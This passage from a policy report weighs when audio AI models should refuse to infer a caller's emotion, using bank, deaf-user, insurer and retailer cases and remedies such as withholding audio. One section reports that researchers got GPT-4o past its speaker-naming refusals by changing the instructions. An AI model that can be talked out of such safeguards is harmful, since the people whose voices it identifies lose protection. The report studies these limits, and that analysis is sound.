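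The 43.1% measures how well GPT-4o followed a rule in the researchers' instructions while other parts of their prompt pushed it to answer. It is not the rate at which GPT-4o refuses to judge emotion without such instructions. He and colleagues say that OpenAI prohibits inferring a speaker's emotional state and trained GPT-4o to refuse. The system card clearly supports this for identifying speakers, but is much less clear about emotion.

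Refusal rates also vary widely with the instructions. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o correctly refused to name speakers 98% of the time. When the Princeton team used different instructions and asked it to name public figures, it refused between 1.5% and 16.1% of the time, depending on the person. A developer's published refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will refuse inside a product, where the developer's customer writes the instructions.

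GPT-4o is now an old model, and there seems to be no published test of how often 2026's commercial voice models refuse to infer emotion. Other research suggests they often answer. Gemini labelled real customer calls for the SoundHound team, and the newer OpenAI and Google models that Shamsaie and Modarressi tested gave usable answers about how synthetic voices sounded. Accuracy tests like the one by Chen and colleagues don't establish how often models refuse, because a model that always answers could do well on them.

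In a useful refusal test, researchers would play the same clips to a model with different descriptions of the speaker: an employee under review, a customer, a patient whose doctor wants to know how she sounds, or nobody in particular. They would count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful answers, and record separately whether the model said "she sounds angry" or "she is angry". They would also need to include real calls, because tests so far have mostly used actors and synthetic voices.

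## Should a capable model refuse to infer a speaker's emotion?

When the bank sends an audio model the clip about the £312 charge and asks how the caller feels, the developer's rules may allow an answer, forbid it or not cover the request. Whether the model should answer is a separate question and depends first on what it would be refusing to do.

### Naming, scoring, adapting and programming

In the simplest case, a person plays a recording and the model names an emotion. A company scoring people at scale makes the same request about every call and stores the answers. The model cannot distinguish the ten-thousandth request from the first. The developer can see how many clips an account sends, so it can better distinguish a curious user from a call centre.

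A voice model can also adapt its own tone without comment, for instance by slowing down when someone sounds upset. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* describes a setting called Affective Dialog, which makes an older Gemini model try to respond to the user's tone of voice and emotional expressions. Adapting this way doesn't require recording an emotion label for the caller. Because nobody asks for it during the call, the model has no request to refuse, and a developer who objected would have to train the model to ignore tone.

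Finally, a model can write software that does any of these things, even if it can't process audio itself. Anthropic's ban on emotion recognition also covers writing such software. The finished program could label a million callers without the model, so it makes little sense for a model to write it after refusing to label one caller's emotion. But researchers who check such software for bias need nearly the same code.

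Critics of emotion recognition rarely address what a model should do when someone asks it to infer a speaker's emotion. The four arguments for refusal below are reconstructed from their work, with the premises spelled out. The verdicts on them are this report's own.

### The voice doesn't support the claim

1. A model shouldn't state something as fact without good evidence.
2. A voice isn't good evidence of what the speaker feels.
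3. So a model shouldn't tell the bank that the caller feels angry.

The evidence on reference labels supports the second premise. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, goes further and argues that part of the problem would survive any improvement in the software. Suppose a large group of annotators labels one clip under the same instructions, and θ*c* is the share who choose label *c*. The share who disagree with the most popular label is then

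*e* = 1 − max θ*c*

In Inoshita's example, two of five annotators choose "confused", two choose "disappointed" and one chooses "neutral". If a much larger group split the same way, *e* would be 0.6, and even an ideal model would match a randomly chosen annotator only 40% of the time. More annotators would give a more precise estimate of the split but wouldn't remove it. If a model answers "confused" with high confidence, its answer doesn't show that the annotators disagreed.

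Poor evidence about what a speaker feels seems to justify hedging rather than refusing. A model can make a weaker claim, such as "Most people would say she sounds angry," which is about listeners and has fairly good evidence behind it. If poor evidence were enough reason to refuse, models would also have to refuse to guess the date of an old photograph.

Defenders of refusal can reply that customers discard the hedge. Wong and colleagues cite Boyd and Andalibi's 2023 analysis of patent applications for emotion recognition at work. Many of the applications treated the output as the truth about someone's inner state and proposed using it to decide whom to hire or fire, or when to call the police. This reply is a good argument for refusing to score emotion at scale, because a database entry of "0.82" omits the qualifier "most people would say", but a poor one for refusing in a conversation,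 where the person who asked can read the whole sentence.

### People haven't agreed to have their feelings read

According to this argument, feelings are private enough that a company needs permission before it uses a machine to infer them. Callers usually haven't given permission, so on this view a model shouldn't help the company infer their feelings.

There is some evidence that people share the first premise. Wong and colleagues cite interview and survey research in which people describe emotion AI as invasive, often for reasons specific to emotion rather than to technology in general. People don't always support these tools even when they are meant to help. In one survey of people seeking help with their mental health, only 49% favoured tools that predict mental health risks.

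People infer each other's moods from their voices all the time without asking. A call worker at a bank forms a view of a caller's mood within seconds and isn't expected to get the caller's consent. Anyone who argues that a model should refuse to do the same without consent has to explain why a machine should have to ask.

One answer is that the worker, who hears 40 callers a day, couldn't say in March how one of them sounded in January, while software can score every call and compare the scores. Callers also know that a person is listening and can adjust how they speak. He and colleagues add that voices are harder to withhold than faces, because someone on a video call can switch off the camera but can't make a phone call without speaking.

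These differences matter, but they are a stronger argument against storing and comparing scores than against inferring emotion. The argument also does not apply when the speaker requests the inference.

### What happens when the software gets better

More accurate software weakens the argument from poor evidence and strengthens the argument from privacy. In the earlier bank example, 500 of the 10,000 calls come from people who feel angry. The detector flags 400 of them and 950 other callers, so 70% of its flags are wrong. A detector that caught 99% of the angry callers and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 495 angry callers and 95 others, so only 16% of its flags would be wrong.

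The complaint that the software misjudges people is now much weaker, because it wrongly labels 95 people as angry instead of 950. But the bank now knows the true feelings of 495 callers instead of 400, and it can rely on what it knows. The extra 95 probably include people who were trying to hide their anger, such as the former hotel worker who lowers her voice when she is furious, and whose feelings would have stayed private if the detector didn't work.

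This follows only if "better" means better at detecting what people feel. Software that matched human listeners perfectly would still mark the hotel worker as calm, because listeners would too. The two arguments can also apply together, since a mediocre detector makes enough errors to harm people while still being right often enough to intrude on them. Current software is roughly at that level when it sorts calm callers from agitated ones.

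People who oppose emotion inference only because it doesn't work should therefore be ready to accept it once it does. Those who oppose it on privacy grounds should expect their objection to grow each year, as models get better at inferring what callers feel.

### The person judged can't contest the result

People ought to be able to challenge judgements that affect them. A caller often doesn't know that she has been given an emotion score, and if she does, she can dispute it only with her own account of how she felt. On this view, a model shouldn't produce judgements that the person judged can't challenge.

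Inoshita defends a similar conclusion without relying on today's error rates. The central premise is that nobody should treat a system's output as the final word on something the system can't determine even in principle. Inoshita then argues that the person having an emotion has the final say on what it means, because that person knows the context, such as the rent that was due on Friday, and because a mistaken label from outside can distort their understanding of themselves.

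Inoshita defines an emotion's meaning as the spread of labels that annotators would assign, but this weakens the derivation because the caller can't recover that spread either. Inoshita answers that the caller doesn't need infallible knowledge of her feelings to have authority over them, because she is the one responsible for making sense of them. This is reasonable, but it rests far more on respect for her autonomy than on the limits of measurement. Better accuracy therefore wouldn't settle the matter, just as a friend who is usually right about someone's moods still doesn't get to overrule that person.

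A bigger objection to refusal is that callers who have no way to contest an emotion label could be given one. Instead of refusal, Inoshita proposes requiring companies that use emotion AI to disclose which emotion they attributed to a person and with what confidence, and to let her correct or reject the label. The caller would have the final say on what she felt but not on what happened, so a fraudster couldn't get a suspicious payment dismissed by saying he was calm.

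The practical reply in favour of refusal is that a model given a seven-second clip can't set up an appeals process or contact the caller. Unless the company has already built such a process, the label will go unchallenged. This is a good reason to refuse to produce labels for other people's files, but it doesn't justify refusing someone who is in the conversation and can say "no, I'm just tired".

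### The model can't see whether the use is lawful

EU law treats callers and call workers differently, and He and colleagues point out that a model may lack the context to determine which setting it is in. On this argument, a model should decline if it can't rule out that it is helping someone break the law.

Put that broadly, the argument proves too much. A model that translates a letter can't rule out that the user stole it.

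A narrower version survives. Let *p* be the chance that a request is unlawful, *H* the harm of answering an unlawful one and *B* the benefit of answering a lawful one. Refusing does more good than harm when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the model should refuse once the chance of unlawful use, *p*, exceeds 10%. Nobody has measured these quantities, but the formula shows why one rule for every request is a bad idea. *p* is close to zero when a user asks about her own voice, and close to one when the instructions include an employee number and a quarterly review in Dublin. A model that is unsure can ask in one sentence whose voice it is.

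### What refusal would cost

A model that ignored tone would miss people in trouble. Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents* (2026) warns that a transcript can look complete and still fail to capture what happened in a conversation. An extreme example is someone who says "I'm fine" through tears. Developers' policies and EU law make exceptions for medical or safety reasons, but most upset callers are not in danger, and a decent listener would still notice that they were upset.

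Ordinary tact also depends on inferring emotion from tone. A person who cheerfully listed account options to a caller whose voice was shaking would seem rude, and so would a voice assistant. If models had to refuse every such inference, they would routinely make this mistake.

Deaf users lose the most from a blanket refusal, because they are asking for information that hearing people get automatically. In 2024 Google announced captions that put intense speech in capitals and label sighs and gasps, though at first they didn't work with phone calls (Ghosh, 2024, *Android’s Expressive Captions uses AI to bring emotion to captions*). A year later it announced that the captions would also carry tags such as "joy" and "sadness" (Cattiau, 2025, *7 ways we’re making Android more accessible*). When Microsoft withdrew emotion inference from its general face service in 2022, it kept the capability for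 accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

Modest evidence suggests that such cues help. *Adaptive Captioning with Emotional Cues* (2026) tested four caption designs with deaf, hard-of-hearing and neurodivergent learners. About 7% found the two designs with live video effective at conveying emotion, compared with 33% and 35% for the two that used visualisations and text effects. Deaf participants tended to prefer those two but complained that emojis distracted them.

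Disabled people who want help interpreting other people's emotions may not want software to interpret their own. In *Inclusive Emotion Technologies* (2024), 20 deaf or hard-of-hearing learners and 20 hearing learners used a system that recognised their emotions while they watched videos. The deaf and hard-of-hearing group worried more about its accuracy and intrusiveness. Autistic people may have similar concerns, because software may misjudge their intonation, even though some would welcome help with a colleague's tone. Support for accessibility tools therefore doesn't justify scoring disabled callers' emotions.

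Refusal may also send customers to less careful products. *EmoNet-Voice* (2025) compared commercial models with EmpathicInsight-Voice, a specialist model built by the same team. Many commercial models refused to judge whether a speaker was intoxicated, while the specialist model answered and scored 0.48, against 0.269 for the runner-up. Customers would have less reason to switch for anger, since Gemini 2.5 Pro answered and scored 0.602, slightly above the specialist's 0.577.

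The argument that someone else will do it can excuse almost anything, so it should be used with care. It is strongest for companies, which can buy or train a classifier that outputs a number with no caveats. A deaf person who wants to know how her sister sounded on a voice message is much less likely to buy or train one. Companies, the users who worry critics most, would therefore find a blanket refusal easiest to get around.

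### Six requests

The table applies the four arguments to six requests. The answers, and the recommendations after them, are judgements and not any developer's policy.

| Request | Does the voice support an answer? | Has the speaker agreed? | Can the speaker contest it? | Is lawful use clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks "do I sound nervous?" | Yes, as a description | Yes | Yes, at once | Usually |
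| A supervisor wants a worker's mood scored | Only roughly | Not freely | Rarely | No, and in the EU it is usually banned |
| A caller is sobbing | Yes | No | Yes, if she is talking to the model | Usually |
| An insurer asks whether a claimant is lying | No | Rarely | Hardly | No |
| A deaf user asks how someone sounded | Yes, as a description | No | Only if the user asks them | Usually |
| A retailer wants live anger scores | Only roughly | Depends on the notice | Rarely | No |

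The nervous user should get an answer. None of the four arguments applies to her, and if she is rehearsing for a job interview, a refusal would not help. The model can tell her that she paused before every number and sped up towards the end, and that many listeners would think she sounded nervous.

The model should refuse the supervisor's request, even outside the EU, because the imbalance of power that motivated the EU's ban exists there too. It could instead check whether the worker explained the refund correctly. If the worker wants to know how she came across, she can ask the model herself, and her request is then similar to the nervous user's.

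The model should respond to the sobbing caller without recording an inference about her emotion. It can slow down, ask whether she is all right and offer to bring in a person. If she was really laughing or coughing badly, the question will have taken only a few seconds. Storing "distressed" in her file would help her much less, and the label could still be there on her next call.

The insurer's request is the clearest case for refusal, because the voice stress products tested on statements known to be true or false did about as well as guessing. Even some developers of emotion software distinguish it from lie detection. *EmotionAI* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing emotion in recorded conversations, states, "Affect inference is not deception detection." A model can still help the insurer by comparing the claimant's account with the documents and suggesting what to ask next. If a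 voice test for lying were validated, poor evidence would no longer be a reason to refuse, but the claimant would still need a way to challenge the result.

The deaf user should get an answer too, even though the other speaker hasn't agreed to it, because a hearing person in the same room would have had the information without asking anyone. The model should say how the voice sounded and how listeners would probably take it, and it doesn't need to keep a record. If the user turns out to be a manager collecting notes on her staff, the model should treat the request like the supervisor's.

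The retailer's request is the hardest to judge. The retailer could use live scores to transfer furious customers from a machine to a person, which most of them would want, or to mark them as troublemakers for years. The model can't tell which will happen, so it seems reasonable for it to decline to score individual callers until the retailer says that callers know about the analysis and can opt out, and that no score will count against them. The retailer might lie, so the developer's contract has to be the main safeguard. In tests, small general-purpose models have also been worse at recognising emotion than specialised classifiers, so the retailer would lose little by using one of those instead.

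### Describing the sound

Instead of saying "she is angry" or refusing to answer, a model can describe the voice, for example as "louder and faster than at the start of the call". OpenAI trained GPT-4o to treat accents in a similar way, by saying what a speaker sounds like. Anyone can check such a description by replaying the clip, and it leaves open whether the bank caller is angry or frightened.

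Descriptions have drawbacks. They reveal little about a caller who was furious from her first word, because she never got louder. Someone deaf from birth may not know what "faster and higher" usually means in a voice, so she needs the probable interpretation as well. Although descriptions work well for answering a person, they do little to restrain a call centre, because a company that wants anger scores can add the labels to neutral descriptions itself.

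A model can also decline only when it is unsure. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) makes "decline to predict" a normal output of a system that forecasts emotions, mostly from text. The method uses held-out conversations to choose a threshold that keeps the average loss per conversation below a set limit. The paper notes that this doesn't limit the error rate among the predictions the system makes. If declining counts as no error, a system that answers 10 turns out of 100 and gets 4 wrong has an error rate of 4% overall and 40% among its answers. The threshold can't replace the paper's other recommendations, which are to tell people they are being monitored and to have a person review high-stakes predictions.

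### Asking whether people agreed

In a consent check, the model asks the company using it whether the speaker knows about the analysis and accepts it. The model can't verify the answer, and a dishonest company will say yes. The check still helps somewhat, because it makes an honest company think about the question and gives the developer a clear reason to close a dishonest one's account. A technical check would be better. The bank's phone system could send audio to the emotion model only after the caller agrees, and stop if she changes her mind.

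*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) defines privacy risk as inferring, keeping or revealing more than the requested task needs, and its examples include inferring emotions that nobody explicitly requested. By that definition, there is no such risk when a retailer requests anger scores, even if the caller asked only for a refund. A consent check is useful only if it covers the caller's agreement as well as the retailer's instructions.

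### Withholding the audio

He and colleagues propose applying the principle of least privilege, a remedy that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Under this principle, which they trace to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, each part of a system should get only the access it needs for its job. A PDF reader, for example, shouldn't be able to use the microphone. Applying the principle to audio models means asking whether a task needs the sound or just a transcript and, if it needs the sound, which parts. A voice assistant that follows commands may need only the words. A pronunciation tutor needs the learner's vowels and intonation, but not her identity or mood.

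Giving a model a transcript instead of audio has an advantage over refusal, because no prompt can extract a shaking voice from a transcript. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) tested how well 13 audio models infer eight private attributes of speakers. With the audio, open models identified gender correctly 93% of the time on average. When the models got a transcript instead, their accuracy across the attributes dropped below random guessing.

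To see what this protection costs, it helps to ask how much the audio adds for a given task. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, calls this the acoustic surplus:

Δ*I* = *I*(*A*; *Y*) − *I*(*T*; *Y*)

Here *I*(*A*; *Y*) measures how much the audio reveals about the right answer, and *I*(*T*; *Y*) measures how much the transcript reveals. When the difference is near zero, a company loses almost nothing by withholding the audio. The table compares Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received audio, with a system that transcribed the speech and passed the text to a 7-billion-parameter language model.

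| Task | Transcript only | Gemini with audio |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 85.0% | 83.6% |
| Positive or negative sentence | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Emotion in dialogue from *Friends* | 51.8% | 51.9% |
| Sarcasm on television | 60.0% | 68.1% |

Audio clearly improved results only for sarcasm, and some of that gain may come from Gemini being a different language model from the one used in the transcript system. Audio barely helped with emotion, which suggests that Gemini made little use of tone, not that tone is uninformative. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, Gemini lost 10.2 points on the sentence task and the transcript system lost 2.6.

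Withholding audio causes other problems. A caller who says "oh, wonderful" about a second wrong charge may look satisfied in the transcript. Nobody will notice that a caller is sobbing unless a separate detector checks the audio for crying and reports only that. Transcripts will be even more misleading for callers whose speech is hard to transcribe.

A compromise would be to remove sensitive traits from the audio and keep the rest. *FeatureSense* (2025) proposes a layer in the device's audio driver that suppresses features that reveal the speaker before any application receives the audio, but notes that contextual information could still leak. *VoxGuard* (2025) found that simple attacks could fully expose traits such as gender and accent, and concluded that such traits need their own defences. He et al. acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well such filtering would work with audio language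 models, or how much useful information it would destroy.

He and colleagues also consider two objections that critics might raise to least privilege. The first is that it adds needless complexity when developers could simply train models to refuse. They reply that users can easily get around current refusals, as their own tests of GPT-4o showed. The second is that it singles out audio, although models can also infer private facts from pictures. They reply that a program can separate a speaker's words from the voice more easily than it can break down an image, because describing a photograph in words usually loses the detail that made it useful.

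The reply about refusals relies on evidence from an old model, and newer models may be harder to persuade. Withholding the audio works regardless of how the model behaves, and a bank that only wants call summaries would lose little by doing it. It would stop the model from writing "clearly upset" in a summary because a caller's voice shook, though the model could still guess at feelings from the words. It does much less to prevent deliberate emotion scoring, because a retailer that wants anger scores from tone can truthfully say that its task needs the audio. Least privilege then gives the developer no reason to withhold it.
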